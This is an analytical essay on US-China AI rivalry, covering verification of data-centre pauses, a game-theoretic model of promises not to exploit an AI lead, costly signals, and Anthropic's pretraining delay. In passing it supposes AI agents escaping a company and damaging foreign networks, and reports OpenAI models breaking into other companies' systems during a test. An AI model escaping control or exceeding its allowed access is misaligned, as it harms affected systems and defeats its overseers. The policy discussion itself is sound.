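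The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company and damage Chinese networks. The Americans could do a lot of good by admitting the accident and explaining how to stop the agents, and the Chinese could test the advice at once. The Chinese would find it much harder to check an assurance that a huge new data centre is not being used for a breakout.

In a crisis, two rivals might show that they are not making a dash for AGI by switching off their largest data centres for a week or two while they talk. Outsiders can detect a large fall in power use far more easily than they can tell one computation from another. The shutdown would be expensive and could not last, so the two sides would need to work out beforehand what to discuss. It would also fail if either side suspected the other of having a secret site.

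Existing measures are modest. After a US-Chinese summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

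Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

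On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks would matter most for the fear of a breakout, but other governments have yet to negotiate the compact.

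An agreement can work without being written down. By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing nuclear weapons, though no treaty required it. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, that this counted as arms control. Each side held back because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

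The pause in nuclear testing was easier to check because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. Modern War Institute recounts that British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces on paper filters after the first Soviet test in 1949. Schelling conceded that the most easily disguised tests might have continued during the pause, but neither side could have secretly set off a large bomb in the open air. A promise to keep humans in control of military AI is much harder to check, because neither government can easily see whether an officer or a machine chose the other's targets.

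## Promises not to exploit a lead

How much a state fears losing the race depends on what it expects the winner to do. If China's leaders were confident that the United States would leave their country and government alone after winning, they would have much less reason to rush or to attack American data centres. Patell and Guest use the term *restraint* for a credible commitment by the United States not to use an AI lead to threaten another state's survival, even if it could easily do so. The United States could still build powerful AI, stay ahead, and compete for trade and influence.

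Some Americans would see this as a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the purpose is to spare the United States a preventive war, which would probably do the country extreme harm even if it won.

### Why a rival would doubt the promise

A promise not to exploit a lead is an extreme case of the commitment problem, because the state will be far stronger when it has to keep the promise than when it made it. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem. A trillion-dollar penalty would hurt a country today, but it might seem small once AI had multiplied the country's economy. Other states also could not easily punish such a country for breaking its promise.

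Leaders and their aims also change, a problem called *type shift*. A new president may want different things, and the current one may too once domination becomes easy. No official has ever held that much power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how an official would use it.

Patell and Guest model this problem. The leading state makes its promise, and its rival then either attacks, in which case each side loses c, or waits until the leader has a decisive advantage. A restrained leader gains nothing by dominating the rival, while an aggressive one gains V minus a penalty m for breaking its promise. If m is at least as large as V, even an aggressive leader keeps its promise.

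The rival would also like to know which kind of leader it faces. A promise doesn't normally reveal this, because an aggressive leader would make it too, to avoid an attack, and decide later whether to break it. The exception is an aggressive leader that is afraid to hold back, for instance because the rival might catch up. If holding back would cost such a leader r, the two kinds of leader behave differently when

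m ≥ V + c and r ≥ c

The first condition makes breaking the promise at least as bad for the aggressive leader as attacking immediately, and the second makes keeping the promise at least as bad too. The aggressive leader therefore refuses to promise, which reveals that it is aggressive.

Suppose that V is 100 and c is 30. An aggressive leader then has these choices:

| Penalty (m) | Cost of holding back (r) | Promise, then break it | Promise and keep it | Refuse and be attacked | What it does |
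|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | −30 | Breaks its promise |
| 110 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −30 | Keeps its promise |
| 120 | 40 | −20 | −40 | −30 | Breaks its promise |
| 150 | 40 | −50 | −40 | −30 | Refuses to promise |

A large enough penalty can do more good than an honest signal. In the second row there is peace even though the rival learns nothing about the leader's character, while in the last row the rival learns the truth about the leader and the result is war. But in the third row the leader breaks its promise despite a penalty larger than the prize, because it fears what the rival might become.

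If the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive leader, the rival must consider how likely it is to face one. If the rival would lose 200 by being dominated, it does better to wait only if it thinks the chance of domination is at most 30/200, or 15 per cent. If each change of government brings a 10 per cent chance of an aggressive leader, the rival still does better to wait after one change but not after two, when the chance has reached 19 per cent. A large enough penalty would avoid this problem because it would restrain whoever was in office.

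### Paying for a promise

Since anyone can make a promise, a rival will look for a cost behind it. Patell and Guest borrow four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When the state pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
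| **Sunk costs** | At once, whatever it does later | Research into making AI systems obey rules about sovereignty |
| **Installment costs** | Later, whatever it does | Funding that research every year |
| **Reducible costs** | At once, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Placing AI chips in a country that could seize them |

Sunk costs can show that a state is willing to fight, because a state that was bluffing might not pay to mobilise its army. They don't work as signals of restraint. In the example above, a restrained state would sacrifice up to 30 to avoid a war in which it would lose 30. An aggressive state would sacrifice up to 130, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 100. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would deter the restrained one even sooner. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Research into obedient AI is an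 especially weak signal, since developers want models that follow their rules anyway.

Tying hands is more promising because it penalizes a state only if that state breaks its word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gained by it, and foreign governments might be too weak to impose a penalty. Patell and Guest think a ruined reputation would still do the United States some harm, because the country could do very well out of powerful AI without becoming a tyrant. They doubt that this would be enough by itself.

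A reducible cost works like a deposit. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement would have to be open-ended, because a state that gets its deposit back on a fixed date could wait until then to attack.

The deposit would also have to be worth at least as much as domination, and AI might make any sum that looks large today trivial. Patell and Guest speculate about depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI can't make more abundant. An aggressive United States might try to take its deposit back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

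### Removing the option to dominate

A *foreclosure guarantee* would make domination impossible, or at least extremely difficult, rather than just penalize it. The United States might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing weapons that could disarm a rival. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when the government asks.

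Developers can't yet reliably make models refuse forbidden requests, since users still find ways around the refusals. Proving to China that American systems would refuse would be harder still. Beijing would have to believe that the American systems it knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones. It would also need proof that nobody had altered the systems since the last check, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply remove its refusals.

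Even a reliable refusal to design weapons might not be enough, because the AI system could still make scientific discoveries that human engineers turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest consider systems that would help only with successors carrying the guarantee, but a rule that no later developer could remove would also preserve mistakes. Safety researchers generally want to be able to correct an AI system's goals.

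The United States could adopt some restraint measures under existing technology, while others depend on inventions that may never work:

| Proposal | Possible now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular talks about how each side would use AI** | Yes | Words cost little |
| **Sovereignty rules in model specifications, which set out how a developer wants its AI to behave** | Yes | Developers can rewrite them |
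| **Senior officials with records of restraint** | Yes | They may leave or change their minds |
| **More congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes** | Yes | It may suggest that new AI weapons are coming |
| **Consulting Congress before using force** | Yes, with a new law | Similar bills have failed |
| **AI chips held abroad as a deposit** | Partly | The United States would give up some sovereignty |
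| **Chips that block dangerous AI abilities** | No | Ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| **Weapons that work only in defence** | No | Their owner could fake an attack |
| **Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike** | No | A rival could fake the evidence |

Whether a law on the use of force covered an attack by AI-run weapons would depend on its wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-run weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

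Patell and Guest use the term *active shields* for weapons that work only in defence. Such a weapon would need a reliable way to detect whether its owner was under attack. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own position, but this would prevent retaliation as well as a first strike.

The automatic penalty has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A switch that cut power to American military data centres would follow the same logic, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

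Patell and Guest don't expect any of the measures available now to be enough by itself. They hope that several together might be.

### How much trust is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. They also point out that the United States only has to reduce the danger a rival perceives enough to keep it from attacking, even if the rival still feels unsafe.

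In the earlier example, that point was 15 per cent. A Russian planner might see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the Americans would get it, and an 80 per cent chance that they would then use it to ruin Russia. The overall danger is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, so Russia attacks. If American measures cut the 80 per cent chance to 40 per cent, the overall danger falls to 12 per cent and Russia does better to wait, even though the planner still distrusts the Americans.

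But if the planner were already certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the same measures would leave the danger at 40 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja's objection therefore becomes stronger as superintelligence gets closer, because rivals will have less doubt about whether an advantage is possible and who will have it. However, a rival that expected to catch up within a few years might only need to trust the promise until then.

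Mazarr puts less weight on trust. His Resilient Equilibrium plan includes mutual pledges not to attack, which would reassure the leader because its data centres are the more likely target, whereas Patell and Guest want to reassure the laggard. The two sides could strike a bargain in which the laggard agreed not to attack and the leader agreed not to exploit its lead. Mazarr's plan includes part of the leader's promise, since he wants the United States to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others.

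He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to settle their fears. He sees the pledges as a basis for further steps, such as working together to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

If superintelligence arrives in many uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, the United States would have chances to build a record of restraint, which a sudden breakout would leave no time for. A state that gained an advantage in cyberattacks and didn't exploit it would give its rivals some evidence of how it would use the next, slightly larger advantage.

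The largest part of Mazarr's programme is resilience, which could help even if the promises failed. Besides protecting AI facilities, he wants better cybersecurity and disaster recovery throughout society, and practice working with damaged systems. In the model, if similar preparations reduced China's loss under American domination from 200 to 60, China could tolerate a 50 per cent chance of a broken promise instead of 15 per cent.

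### Anthropic's six-week delay

Slowing down is another way to try to reassure rivals. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's *alignment*, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment.

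A delay doesn't limit what anyone would do with a lead, so it isn't restraint in Patell and Guest's sense. As a signal, it is a sunk cost, because Anthropic has lost the six weeks whatever it does next. A company that hoped to dominate might accept the same loss to look responsible.

The delay may be a large sacrifice for Anthropic without slowing AI very much. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and thinks the estimate is slightly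 too low. On these figures, a laggard gains about one day for every two or three weeks of delay, which is hardly enough to catch up.

Anthropic's other commitment, which could matter more, is to wait 14 days, as an experiment, after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing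 to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

### What Beijing could learn from a pause

A foreign government would first want to know whether the pause was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of training. Satellite images could not resolve this question, because they can show that a data centre is busy but not what it is doing. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic could check, but the Chinese government would have to trust people an American company had invited.

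When Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown, it said that companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the world lacked the tools to deliberately control the pace of AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable, not a series of one-off decisions.

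The reason for a pause also matters, because a pause that a company has little choice about reveals less about what it would willingly give up. After OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during a test, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic says its own delay was voluntary, but the delay could still alarm the rival it was supposed to calm, because a suspicious government might wonder whether the company was hiding an incident or whether its next model was so powerful that it needed special protection.

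Part of the delay would be unwelcome to Beijing even if it believed everything Anthropic said, because better security for the weights would make it harder for China to catch up by stealing a model. Anthropic was also not offering to give up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, and wants talks with China alongside continued export controls. He also supports three bills that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes as ways to slow down or restrain China.

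Chinese reactions to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, suggest how Beijing might interpret this. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee, a China analyst quoted there, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to advanced computing. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's safety campaign as a way to strengthen the company's market position, and stresses its work for the American defence establishment.

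Some Chinese engineers share the distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu expects AI to end his own career but sees no point in slowing down, since other companies would build the same systems anyway. If Anthropic delayed, he would have a reason to reconsider only if he thought the others would stop too.

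A company also cannot make promises for its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. Beijing may therefore see Anthropic's models as part of American power, but a pause by Anthropic doesn't bind OpenAI, the Pentagon or the next president.

Lifland would go much further than Anthropic and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown and, if China insisted on racing, would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Beijing would still need a way to verify the pause, but it would gain time to catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a pause of that length could erase the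 entire American lead.
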